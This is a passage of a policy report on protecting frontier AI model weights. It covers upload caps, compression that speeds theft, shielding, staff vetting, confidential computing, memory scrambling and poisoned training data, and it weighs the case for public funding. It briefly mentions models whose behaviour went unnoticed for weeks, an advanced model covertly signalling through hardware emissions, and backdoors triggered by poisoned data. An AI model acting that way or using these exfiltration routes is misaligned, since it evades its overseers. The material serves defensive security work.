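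A cap gives the defender time, but that helps only if someone is looking for the theft. If the security team has a 1 per cent chance of noticing it each day, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. For a thief who needs 18 days, the chance is about 83 per cent. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover what its models were doing in 2026, so an 18-day theft would be worrying even at a well-funded company.

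RAND includes hardware limits on output at SL4, but its experts disagreed heatedly about them. Some thought the limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They could both be right about different systems, because a cap suits a model that writes text for a few hundred researchers but is a very poor fit for a service that sends video to millions of people. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket, or from leaking secrets small enough to fit in a short message, such as the techniques behind a model.

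### What compression does to the cap

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far a thief could compress a model before sending it out. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but rarely by more than about four times, because the compressed version still has to work well and run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with a little more training. The researchers report that a thief could compress a model by 16 to 100 times with little loss. In their example of theft through a public AI service, this cut the time needed from months to days.

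The evidence for the lower end of that range is mixed. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about sixteenfold and then repaired it with further training, its score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But when they compressed a model with 7 billion weights roughly tenfold, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on a test where guessing scores about 25. They gave the larger model far less repair training, and a determined thief could do more.

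The evidence for the highest figures is weaker still. They come from a 70-billion-weight model whose weights stayed close to their original values after extreme compression, but Brown and colleagues did not repair that model or run full tests on it. Larger models did seem easier to compress, so frontier models could be easier to steal if the pattern continues. However, a frontier developer may already store its models in compressed form, in which case a thief could not shrink them as much further. A tenfold reduction in size is a sensible assumption when choosing a cap, though nobody has publicly shown that a stolen frontier model would keep its full performance after it.

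A developer can compensate by tightening the cap. If the file shrinks sixteenfold, a limit of about 60 kilobits per second brings the time back to roughly 185 days, but it leaves only about 1,300 words a second for everyone using the enclave. Brown and colleagues recommend strict upload limits of this kind, and suggest keeping language models on separate servers from systems that produce images and sound, which must send out much more data.

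They also tested three changes to the weights themselves:

- **Making weights harder to compress.** Extra training raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent.
- **Changing the weights at intervals.** The model behaves exactly as before, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. An attacker can undo much of this mathematically, although recovering a whole model proved far harder than recovering one layer.
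- **Adding a forensic watermark.** This is a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary retraining.

Brown and colleagues prefer the watermark because it is cheap and works reasonably well, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark also does not prevent theft or release. It helps a developer work out which copy leaked, and perhaps take legal action, but only if the stolen file turns up. If a foreign intelligence service keeps the file to itself, the developer may never be able to examine it. Upload limits therefore seem the better investment against states, and watermarks are a cheap addition that would help most after a public leak.

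### Shielded rooms and two-person rules

The physical rules in the draft draw on US standards for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People must enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Shielding must keep radio signals in, and power equipment must prevent outsiders from learning about the computing inside by monitoring its electricity use. Racks in the enclaves need further shielding that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

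Shielded rooms protect against eavesdropping, hidden devices and intruders who follow an employee through a door. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might deliberately vary the signals its hardware gives off to communicate with the outside. Shielding does not slow the computers down, but staff have to leave their phones outside, can't hold video calls in the room and can't do this work from home. Adding shielding to a finished data centre would be difficult, which is one reason to decide early.

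Under two-person rules, two authorised people must approve any sensitive operation on protected weights, and two must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area. One bribed employee or one stolen login is then not enough to steal the weights. The rules also reduce accidents, because a second person may spot a mistake. They can't stop two people who conspire, although changing the pairs regularly makes that harder. Researchers would lose time waiting for a colleague to approve routine tasks, and a developer that works around the clock would need more qualified staff on every shift.

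### Vetting the staff

The draft sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, from those with ordinary access to company systems up to the custodians of the weights.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; new checks every 18 months at level 1 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
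| 3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with references | Report travel; accept the two-person rule |
| 5 | The same interviews and the most intensive monitoring; new checks every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Vetting makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to plant an agent, and it may reveal debts or contacts that make an employee vulnerable to pressure. It does little to prevent careless mistakes. New researchers may have to wait for clearance before starting useful work, and some talented people will prefer an employer with less intrusive checks.

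Taken literally, the access rules could make this much more expensive. Every terminal on the SL5 network has to be in a secure area, and anyone below level 5 has to be supervised constantly while inside. A developer would have to clear most of its researchers to level 5, the level meant for weight custodians, or have someone watch them all day. A later version will probably have to relax this rule if hundreds of researchers are to use the network.

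Company vetting is also weaker than the government's. A private employer can ask about someone's foreign contacts, but it can't check the answers against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the best a private company could feasibly do, and suspect that adequate vetting may require classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to work with willing AI companies, including by helping with vetting.

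How to treat foreign staff is the most contentious part of personnel security. Just Security reports that US officials floated barring foreign employees at American developers from access to frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. A blanket ban would be easy to administer, but it would shut out many honest researchers and would not stop an American citizen who needs money from selling the weights. Checking individuals is slower but fits the threat better. The task force has not yet settled how to check people whose records are in another country.

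### How long would it take?

Rough guesses put SL3 about one year away, SL4 two to three years and SL5 at least five, though much depends on where a company starts. The main chapters of RAND's 2024 report give no such timetable and note only that some of the work for SL5 may take years.

The one-year estimate for SL3 may be optimistic. Thiergart thought most frontier developers were already moving towards SL3 in May 2025, so by that estimate they should have reached it by the middle of 2026. But the Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI in July 2026. They did not reach weights, so the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI's weights fell short of SL3, though it would be unexpected at a company that had put all the SL3 measures in place.

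The task force wants to reach SL5 sooner than the five-year estimate. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to make SL5 an option within three years, and the draft aims for 2028 or 2029. Neither RAND nor the task force reconciles these timetables, but much of the difference probably comes from what each one counts.

The most important difference is that RAND's levels also cover models that serve the public over the internet. The task force leaves these out, which avoids one of the hardest parts of the problem. RAND thought that serving the public at SL5 would need more research. Such a service has to send out far more data than the bandwidth cap allows. Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text. Those answers alone come to about 280 megabits per second, enough to carry a two-terabyte file in 16 hours. A developer could divide the traffic among many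 servers with separate caps, but the total would still be far above one megabit per second.

It also matters when the five years begin. If they began when RAND published its scale in 2024, they end in 2029, within the task force's range. If they begin when a company commits the money, a developer that starts now would not be ready before late 2031.

The task force is also aiming for readiness, which is easier than running everything under SL5 rules. A developer could build the shielded rooms, buy suitable equipment and vet its custodians while most of its researchers kept working as before. It would then spend most of the six months moving people and projects onto the protected network. That seems possible only if the developer doesn't still have to construct a building or vet hundreds of staff.

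No developer controls the whole schedule. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to have security features that current products only partly provide. Manufacturers need years to add these features, and customers have to request them before a chip's design is final. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Vetting would also be partly outside a developer's control if it turns out to need government help. Buildings and procedures could well be ready by 2029, but the chips and the clearances look much less certain.

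RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, but says a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest work immediately. Any developer that wants SL5 by 2029 is in this position, and would have to commit to buildings and chip designs now, before it knows whether its models will need them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to do this work on hardware, software, staff and facilities together.

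## Which defences still need research?

Money and construction alone would not get a developer to SL5, because some of the technology doesn't exist yet. Today's AI chips can hide weights from much of the software around them, but they offer little protection against a skilled attacker who gets physical access to the server. Nobody can reliably detect poisoned training data or prove that a whole data centre's software does only what it should. Companies are already working on the parts of these problems that customers will pay for, so public research money would probably help most with the parts that mainly matter against intelligence services.

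### How specialists rank the problems

The most systematic ranking comes from a survey by Gekker and colleagues, published in July 2026. They started with five interviews and a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then scored each project for importance. Seven other specialists estimated how much effort each would take.

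Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, came fourth for importance. The secure weight module, a sealed device for holding and running a model, came eighth. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, came ninth. (The last two were ninth and tenth before the researchers merged some overlapping topics.)

All three did badly on cost-effectiveness. Of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the paper, confidential computing came last. The formula was

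cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

A project with nine existing efforts therefore gets a tenth of the score it would get with none. A low score means the work is hard, many others are already doing it, or both. But the formula counts every existing effort as equally useful, so a cloud company that hides customers' data from its own staff may count for as much as a laboratory studying physical attacks on chips. The low score therefore gives a public funder good reason to avoid duplicating commercial work, but is only weak evidence that it should avoid the whole field.

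The importance ranks are also fragile. Participants gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one top mark counts as much as ten of the next mark down. Confidential computing's average of 42.73 is exactly what eleven raters would produce if four gave it the top mark and seven gave it the next:

(4 × 100 + 7 × 10) ÷ 11 = 42.73.

If one of those four had chosen the lower mark, the average would have been 34.5 and confidential computing would have dropped to about tenth place. The more robust finding is that everyone who rated it seems to have thought it important.

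The authors declared several commercial interests. Irregular could profit from the recommendations on red-teaming, audits, standards and public-private partnerships. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up whose products overlap with the recommendations on formal verification. The disclosure doesn't list an interest in confidential computing or the weight module, although Irregular, under its former name, wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential computing in 2025. The workshop participants came largely through the researchers' professional networks. They only ranked the projects, and individual authors wrote the technical descriptions afterwards.

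### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption can't protect weights while a chip is using them. Confidential computing does the work inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read, including its operating system and its administrator. On an AI chip, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which never leaves it.
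2. When the chip starts up, it records a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with that key. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version. If they match, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
4. The chip blocks the rest of the machine from part of its memory, and then decrypts the weights there.
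5. The chip encrypts the results before the rest of the machine can touch them.

The order of the steps matters. If the chip decrypted the weights before blocking access, a compromised machine could copy them in between.

Much of the technology for confidential computing is already on sale. Intel, AMD and Amazon offer versions for ordinary processors, and Nvidia offers one for its AI chips. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it in services for the public. AI companies have good commercial reasons to adopt it. Customers in regulated industries want to know that the AI provider's staff can't read their data, and a developer can rent out its model on hardware it doesn't own without handing over the weights.

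Thiergart and colleagues find two important gaps in the protection of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. First, the AI chip's memory isolation and its checks on code both depend on a trusted execution environment in the machine's main processor, so an attacker who breaks into that processor may be able to reach the weights as well. Second, chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

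*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that physical access is a serious problem because Nvidia's system encrypts data on its way to the chip but leaves the weights unencrypted in the chip's main memory. Access controls keep other programs out, but they don't stop someone from attaching a probe and reading the memory. Encrypting that memory would badly slow the model because the chip has to reread the weights for every new token.

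The protection also stops at the edge of the chipmaker's own network. The largest protected group of Nvidia chips is a single rack of its newer Vera Rubin system, which may not share some of Blackwell's faults. A large training run covers many racks, and confidential computing does not encrypt the ordinary network connections between them. The developer has to protect those connections some other way, and even one machine without confidential computing would leave a gap in the protection.

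Even if every program on the chip is approved, an attacker could combine programs to steal the weights. Suppose one program copies a block of numbers and another outputs numbers. Both are harmless on their own and probably necessary, but an attacker who controls the main processor could run the first on the weights and the second on the copy. Security engineers call this a composition attack, and current chips have no defence against it.

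Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that treats the main processor as untrusted. The AI chip controls access to its own memory, and its built-in software checks that tasks arrive in an approved order. The other is to combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help but creates more work for the developer. It is unclear whether either method could handle everything a developer does. Research on a model's internal workings is likely to be the hardest case because the order of operations changes with each experiment.

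Many of the other gaps are ordinary engineering problems. Different manufacturers' chips produce attestations in different formats, and security teams need ways to investigate a break-in without opening the protected area. Most existing work also covers running models rather than training them. Jain and colleagues cite slowdowns of about 10 to 20 per cent, which helps explain why most developers still run their models without this protection. Industry will probably solve many of these problems itself. Public money looks most useful for protection against spies in the server room, which industry has less reason to pay for because few ordinary customers ask for it.

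### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is a cheaper attempt to protect weights in a chip's memory using only software.

Software for running models usually stores the weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, layer after layer. An attacker who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and put the model back together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them around the memory in two-megabyte pieces. It also fills the connection's spare capacity to the chip with meaningless traffic. The legitimate software keeps track of where everything is, so the model's answers don't change.

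The researchers tested this by copying a chip's memory and trying out possible arrangements of the pieces. In about eight hours, they could rebuild models of up to 11 gigabytes without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. They also simulated an attacker who records traffic on the connection, since a real attack would have needed custom hardware. In that simulation, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of a small stolen classifier from about 90 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing.

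CloakLM adds little delay. Scrambling took about a second and a half per chip, and the meaningless traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. After that, models of 8 to 30 billion weights ran with no measured slowdown, provided the memory wasn't rescrambled too often.

It is less clear how well CloakLM would work against a determined state. Sixty-four megabytes make only 32 pieces, but those have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, too many to try. A better attacker would look for pieces that fit together, and could spend years doing so because a stolen copy of the memory doesn't expire. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. At that rate, copying two terabytes would take only about five and a half hours.

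CloakLM also assumes that the machine running the model is trustworthy, because anyone who controls that machine can find where the pieces are. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. CloakLM seems a worthwhile extra defence against a dishonest technician or another customer in a shared data centre. It needed only about 300 lines of code, so a modest research grant could pay for several similar projects, including attempts to break CloakLM.

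### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would be a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the computing that uses them, and never releases them in readable form. Banks already protect cryptographic keys this way, using hardware security modules that sign or decrypt messages on request but never reveal the key. Doing the same for a model is much harder because the device would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI processor instead of a fairly simple chip.

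The chip that Gekker and colleagues describe has no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy its memory. One part of the memory holds the weights and can be written only once. Another holds the questions, the intermediate results and the answers. Fixed circuits connect the two, and a separate monitor raises an alarm if the chip does anything unexpected. The design is simple enough that engineers might be able to prove it is secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

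Nobody has built the complete module, and it is likely several years away from production. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent.

The interface needs the most basic research. Even a perfectly sealed module has to give answers, and each answer reveals a little about the weights inside. The module could hide the model's written reasoning, return only the most likely tokens, or add small random errors, but all of these could make it less useful to honest users. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations are safe for hardware security modules, but there is no comparable research for AI. The module also can't prevent distillation, which needs only the answers.

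Another limitation of the proposed module is that it only runs finished models. During training, the weights would still be on ordinary chips, where a thief could take them. A chip designed so closely around today's models might also be out of date by the time it was ready.

No company sells such a device because a chipmaker would have to design a separate product for a handful of developers, and it would do less than the chips they already buy. A government could fund the early research and a prototype, but it should probably wait for progress on the interface before paying for a full-scale device.

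### Tampering and stray signals

Both confidential computing and the weight module need better protection against people with physical access to the hardware. Anti-tamper technology detects when someone opens or probes a device and can erase its contents before they get anything useful. Emission control stops a device's power use and radio signals from revealing what it is doing.

The main US standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140-3, is a starting point, but it was not explicitly designed for attacks by leading states. Most security chips also need to protect only the small area that holds the keys. An AI chip has readable weights throughout its memory and computing circuits, so the protection has to cover nearly all of it. Sealing an AI chip is awkward because it needs a lot of power and cooling.

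Some of the relevant knowledge already exists inside the US government, which Nevo notes has been unwilling to share some of its anti-tamper technology. He wants agencies to license or release what they can and help manufacturers include it in their standard designs. He also proposes public testbeds where specialists would try to break into AI hardware. These could be especially valuable because a company can't easily test its chips against attack methods that only intelligence services know.

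Funding may matter less here than permission to share the technology. Sharing it widely would let foreign intelligence services study it and perhaps find ways around it, in American weapons as well as in AI chips. Licensing it to a few vetted manufacturers would reduce that risk but limit how many chips could use it.

Research on emissions might save money. Engineers know how to shield a room or a rack, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether AI racks need the full government specification or a weaker one. Measuring what real racks emit would help settle this before developers spend heavily on shielding.

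### Proving software safe, or rewriting it

Nevo writes that a leading developer's software can have billions of lines of code. No team could check all of it by hand, and testing can only show that a program worked in the cases tested. Formal verification can show that a program has a given property in every case.

Suppose that a device caps outgoing data at *B* bytes per day from a weight enclave. It tracks the amount sent so far, *s*, and the remaining allowance, *a*. At the start of the day, *s* = 0 and *a* = *B*. Before sending a packet of *p* bytes, the device checks that *p* is no larger than *a*, then adds *p* to *s* and subtracts *p* from *a*. The total *s* + *a* always equals *B*, and the check keeps *a* from falling below zero, so *s* can never exceed *B*, whatever packets an attacker tries to send.

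A proof like this covers only what it describes. An attacker might restart the device to reset the count, or send a message through the timing of the packets instead of their contents. The proof also assumes that the chip works properly and that the compiler correctly turns code into machine instructions. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose verifying much more of the system, including compilers, the software that divides a machine among several users, and the logs that investigators use after an attack.

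Until recently, few engineers could prove properties of software, and doing so took an enormous amount of labour. Companies had little reason to pay for it, especially for software that they change every week. AI could make it much cheaper. A model can write the proof while a small, reliable program checks every step, so the model doesn't have to be trustworthy. People still have to decide which properties to prove, and even a flawless proof doesn't help if they choose the wrong one.

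Another approach is to rewrite old software in a safer language. C and C++ let a faulty program read or change memory it should not access, and attackers often exploit these faults. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this. TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to automate the translation of C into Rust. Nevo proposes expanding it to include tools that improve programs available only in compiled form.

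Automatic translation is risky because the new program may not behave exactly like the old one. Gekker and colleagues suggest tools that would prove the two versions equivalent. They also warn that AI systems often write insecure code, even though AI was producing about half of Google's new code by early 2026. Rust also doesn't protect against stolen passwords or badly chosen access rules.

Verifying or rewriting everything is unrealistic for now, so it makes sense to start with small components that many other defences depend on, such as the device that caps outgoing data, the server that releases keys, and the interface to the weight enclave. If public money paid for verified versions of these, every developer could use them.

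### Poisoned data and tampered components

An attacker who can't get into a disconnected network may still be able to get malicious text into it, for example by publishing web pages that a developer will probably collect as training data. A model trained on these pages might behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, then write flawed code or help someone steal the weights. Malicious text can also target a finished model, perhaps by causing an AI code reviewer to approve a dangerous program.

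The task force's screening rules cover everything a model might read, including images, audio and code. A skilled attacker can keep adjusting malicious material until the detector misses it. A detector that wrongly flags one document in a thousand would also produce a million false alarms in a collection of a billion documents, and checking them at a minute each would take one person about eight working years. A less sensitive detector would save time but let more attacks through.

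The draft SL5 standard lets developers check only a sample of the flagged material. It also tells them to record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can rescan the data when detectors improve. Rescanning is sensible, but finding poisoned data later doesn't remove its effects from a model already trained on it.

AI companies have their own reasons to want clean data, but nobody knows how to guarantee it, so this is the kind of basic research that governments often fund. Researchers would have to be careful about what they publish, because a detailed description of a detector also helps people evade it.

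Hardware can also arrive compromised. Someone who alters a chip at the factory can install a backdoor that defeats every other protection. Attestation may not reveal the backdoor, because an altered chip can still contain a genuine key. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These can catch many counterfeit parts, but a tiny, deliberate change among billions of transistors would be far harder to find.

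The US government's Trusted Foundry programme might help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working on government contracts. Nevo also proposes tracking components from the factory to the data centre, including their shipping routes. This is mostly organisational work that could begin well before anyone can reliably inspect a finished AI chip.

### Secure links between sites

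The ban on network links between weight enclaves may be unnecessary if encrypted long-distance connections can withstand attacks by a leading state. The main danger is that the encryption devices may have faults in their software or in how they handle keys. The US National Security Agency certifies a stronger class of device, called Type 1, for the government and its contractors. Other companies have to use commercial models, and the task force isn't sure that these are good enough. Over short distances, a developer can also run its cables through hardened pipes with alarms, but this is hardly practical between distant cities.

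This uncertainty may be one of the cheapest to reduce. Government specialists who know how states attack such devices could test the commercial ones, or the government could let developers use Type 1 equipment. A safe device blocks all traffic when something goes wrong, so engineers would still need a way to keep the connection running. If the tests went well, the task force could relax one of the most expensive rules in its standard; otherwise, developers would know to plan their data centres around single sites.

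### How ready each defence is

Nevo wants public research on AI hardware to reach at least level 5 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where engineers test components in realistic conditions. Academic projects often stop before that, and companies may not want to take over until later. For most of the problems, parts of a solution work today and others are far from level 5.

| Problem | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs basic research |
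|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Protection from much of the surrounding software, within one rack at most | Isolation controlled by the AI chip; common attestation formats; use in training | Preventing composition attacks in all kinds of work |
| Scrambled memory | Prototype for small models | Tests on frontier models and against cleverer attackers | Knowing how hard reassembly really is |
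| Secure weight module | Nothing comparable for AI | A sealed AI processor with tamper protection | An interface that limits what answers reveal |
| Anti-tamper and emission control | Shielded rooms and racks; protection for small security chips | Adapting government technology to AI chips; measuring emissions | Resisting the most capable states' physical attacks |
| Formal verification | Proofs for small, well-defined programs | Verified data caps, key servers and network controls | Proofs covering most of a data centre's software |
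| Rewriting old software | Writing new programs in Rust | Automatic translation of large C programs | Proving that large translated programs behave identically |
| Poisoned data | Isolation, basic screening and human review | Faster review and repeat scanning | Detection that a skilled attacker can't evade |
| Tampered components | Supplier checks, X-rays and electrical tests | Tracking parts from factory to data centre | Finding tiny changes in finished AI chips |
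| Links between sites | Two encryption devices from different suppliers | Testing against state methods; backup devices that fail safely | Training across sites with very little data exchange |

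## Why should public money protect private companies' models?

If a frontier model were stolen, its developer would lose some business, but much of the harm could fall on other people, such as the victims of cyberattacks that the stolen model made possible. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. That is a good reason for a government to act, but not necessarily to pay, because it could order companies to protect their models. Public money is easiest to justify for research that every developer can use and for work that only a state can do.

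### Who bears the loss

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. A developer whose model is stolen can go on selling access to it. The developer may lose customers to someone using the copy, and its reputation will suffer if the news gets out. But it won't pay for externalities such as the damage criminals do when they use the model to shut down a hospital network, or the military advantage that a hostile state gains.

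In his essay for IFP, Nevo argued that companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm. He gave the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime. His example is sabotage, but the same incentive problem applies to theft.

Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Secret theft by an intelligence service could cause all three kinds of harm. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a hack, so the company might face no consequences while its users and national security suffer.

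The market gives companies some incentive to protect their models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The same incentive could work for security when a break-in would harm customers, for example by exposing their data. It does little to protect people who aren't customers from attacks that use a stolen copy of the model.

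One developer's security failure can also harm the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a serious AI accident to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which hurt the whole industry's reputation. Each developer therefore benefits when its rivals are secure, but has some reason to leave the expense to them.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented and only show how the argument works. Suppose that security costing $1 billion a year cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $50 billion. The expected benefit is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the loss:

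company: (0.10 − 0.04) × $5 billion = $0.3 billion a year

society: (0.10 − 0.04) × $50 billion = $3 billion a year

The company would lose $0.7 billion a year by buying this security, so it has no financial reason to buy it, but society would gain a net $2 billion. The government could pay the company a little over $0.7 billion a year to make the purchase worthwhile, or pass a law requiring the company to cover the full amount itself.

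Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is.

| Change to the example | Company's yearly gain | Society's yearly gain | Who gains more than the security costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | Society only |
| The chance of theft falls only to 9% | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion | Neither |
| The chance starts at 2% and falls to 0.8% | $0.06 billion | $0.6 billion | Neither |
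| Society would lose only $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | Neither |
| The company would lose $25 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Both |
| Security costs $4 billion a year | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | Neither |

With the other figures unchanged, the spending is worthwhile for society if a theft would cost society more than about $16.7 billion, or if the spending cuts the chance of theft by more than two percentage points. Even perfect security would save the company only $0.5 billion a year, too little to justify the spending. The externality explains why the company won't pay, but whether anyone should depends on how much harm a theft would do and how well the defences work. Nobody has good figures for either.

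The harm is especially uncertain. An estimate of $50 billion is far too low if a stolen model helps someone start a pandemic, and far too high if the model only gives a foreign ministry a better research assistant for a few months. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, note that there is little precedent for AI security failures that seriously harmed society, so policy may depend on how policymakers perceive the risk. They cite Meta's chief AI scientist, who in 2023 called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". Anyone who agrees with him should put society's loss much lower and probably oppose the spending.

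Public money should buy extra security at SL4 and SL5, where companies are likely to buy too little on their own. Gekker and colleagues argue that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while a growing share of its benefits goes to society. Companies will normally buy the cheap early layers themselves, so a government that pays for those layers gains almost nothing.

### The price of going first

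For most developers, the time lost to tighter security matters more than the money spent on guards and equipment. According to Brundage, a company that tightened security dramatically on its own would slow its research and its products, and might lose annoyed researchers to a nearby competitor. He wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, when he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival. When leads are that short, even a small slowdown is serious. A company with a three-month lead that works a quarter more slowly than its rival will lose the whole lead in a year.

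Every developer might prefer that they all slow down slightly and that no model weights are stolen or accidentally released, but none wants to slow down first. Many have made voluntary commitments, but Mitch and colleagues see no assurance that developers will keep them when security conflicts with commercial interests.

A subsidy doesn't really solve this problem, because it can cover the cost of a shielded room but can't restore three months of lost research. A rule that binds every domestic rival equally would help more, though it wouldn't bind competitors abroad. Public research into less disruptive ways to protect weights could also help. The competitive penalty is therefore a better argument for regulation and public research than for payments to individual companies.

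Better security could also make the race worse. Winning is worth less if rivals can easily steal the winner's model and erase its lead, so protecting the weights could give developers more reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* presents this only as a plausible effect. The opposite could also happen, because a developer that knows its lead is safe can take more time for careful testing. There seems to be no evidence about which effect is larger.

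### Research that everyone can use

Some security research is a public good. Once a device that caps the data leaving a weight enclave has been designed and tested, every developer can use the design without leaving less for the others. Suppose the design costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to each of five developers. None will pay for it alone, although it is worth $150 million to the five together.

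Brundage's priorities for government and philanthropic funding are rigorously tested confidential computing that works for full-size models, and free, well-documented software for hardened interfaces to the weights, with worked examples for different chips and types of model. Each company would still need some software of its own, but developers share many tools and therefore many weaknesses. He compares this support to nuclear security, where countries with better controls have helped others guard their weapons because almost nobody benefits from unsecured ones.

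Five rich companies could split the cost themselves. They know one another and already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so free-riding should be easier to overcome than in a field with thousands of beneficiaries. The better argument for public funding is that a group of leading developers would have little reason to design for smaller firms, universities or government agencies, and might keep its results private. A government could insist on publication, except for details that would mainly help attackers.

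### What only a state can do

Companies can't buy some of the help they need. Gekker and colleagues list several powers that private firms lack, including counterintelligence against foreign spies and the authority to run secure sites with classified protections. Only a government can negotiate with other governments about theft, or threaten them with consequences. The specialists they surveyed ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important project.

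Staff vetting is a good example, because only a government can check people's answers against intelligence files. Lying to government investigators can also have legal consequences beyond losing the job. An ordinary company check covers little more than criminal records and past employment, which may not be enough to catch a professional infiltrator. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs at American companies.

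Companies also need government help to test their defenses realistically, because commercial testers lack a state's secret tools. Nevo proposed quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military cyber units would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* concludes that AI companies can't deal with hostile states alone, because they lack the government's tools, authorities and resources. The argument is convincing for tools and authorities but less so for resources, since the leading companies have plenty of money and could pay fees for government vetting and testing. Still, an agency needs a public budget to hire and train specialists before it can offer these services.

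The government's experience with earlier partnerships may not transfer easily to AI, either. Gekker and colleagues point out that those partnerships mostly dealt with technology the government itself was developing, so it could require strong security from the start. With AI, it would be joining projects that private companies already run.

### Couldn't the companies pay?

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should help companies that can raise billions from investors. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to improve security without government help. In the invented example, however, the company could afford the $1 billion but would lose money by spending it.

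A government could require AI companies to pay for their own security. This would cost taxpayers little beyond the inspectors. The cost would fall on each company's owners and customers, who benefit most from its model, and the requirement would apply to all domestic rivals at once. American law already requires nuclear plants, electricity companies and health-care providers to meet security standards. After studying seven such schemes, Mitch and colleagues judged that, of their four options, government-enforced standards would achieve the most security and the widest compliance but burden the industry most. They judged that voluntary cooperation would achieve the least security and compliance but burden the industry least. These are informed predictions, since nobody has tried all four options on AI companies.

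For measures that already exist, a mandate therefore looks better than a subsidy. It works less well for others, because a law can't make a company run its own counterintelligence service or install an SL5 chip that nobody has built. A mandate might push companies to invent what they need, but they would then duplicate much of each other's work in private. Strict rules could also hold back American developers while Chinese ones carry on as before.

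Liability could also make companies pay, by requiring a developer to compensate the people harmed by its stolen model. If it worked perfectly, the company would face the full $50 billion loss and would spend $1 billion to avoid it. But the victims would have to prove which model the attacker used and where it came from. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the developer owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could fix this for smaller developers but would add little for the largest, which already control enormous assets.

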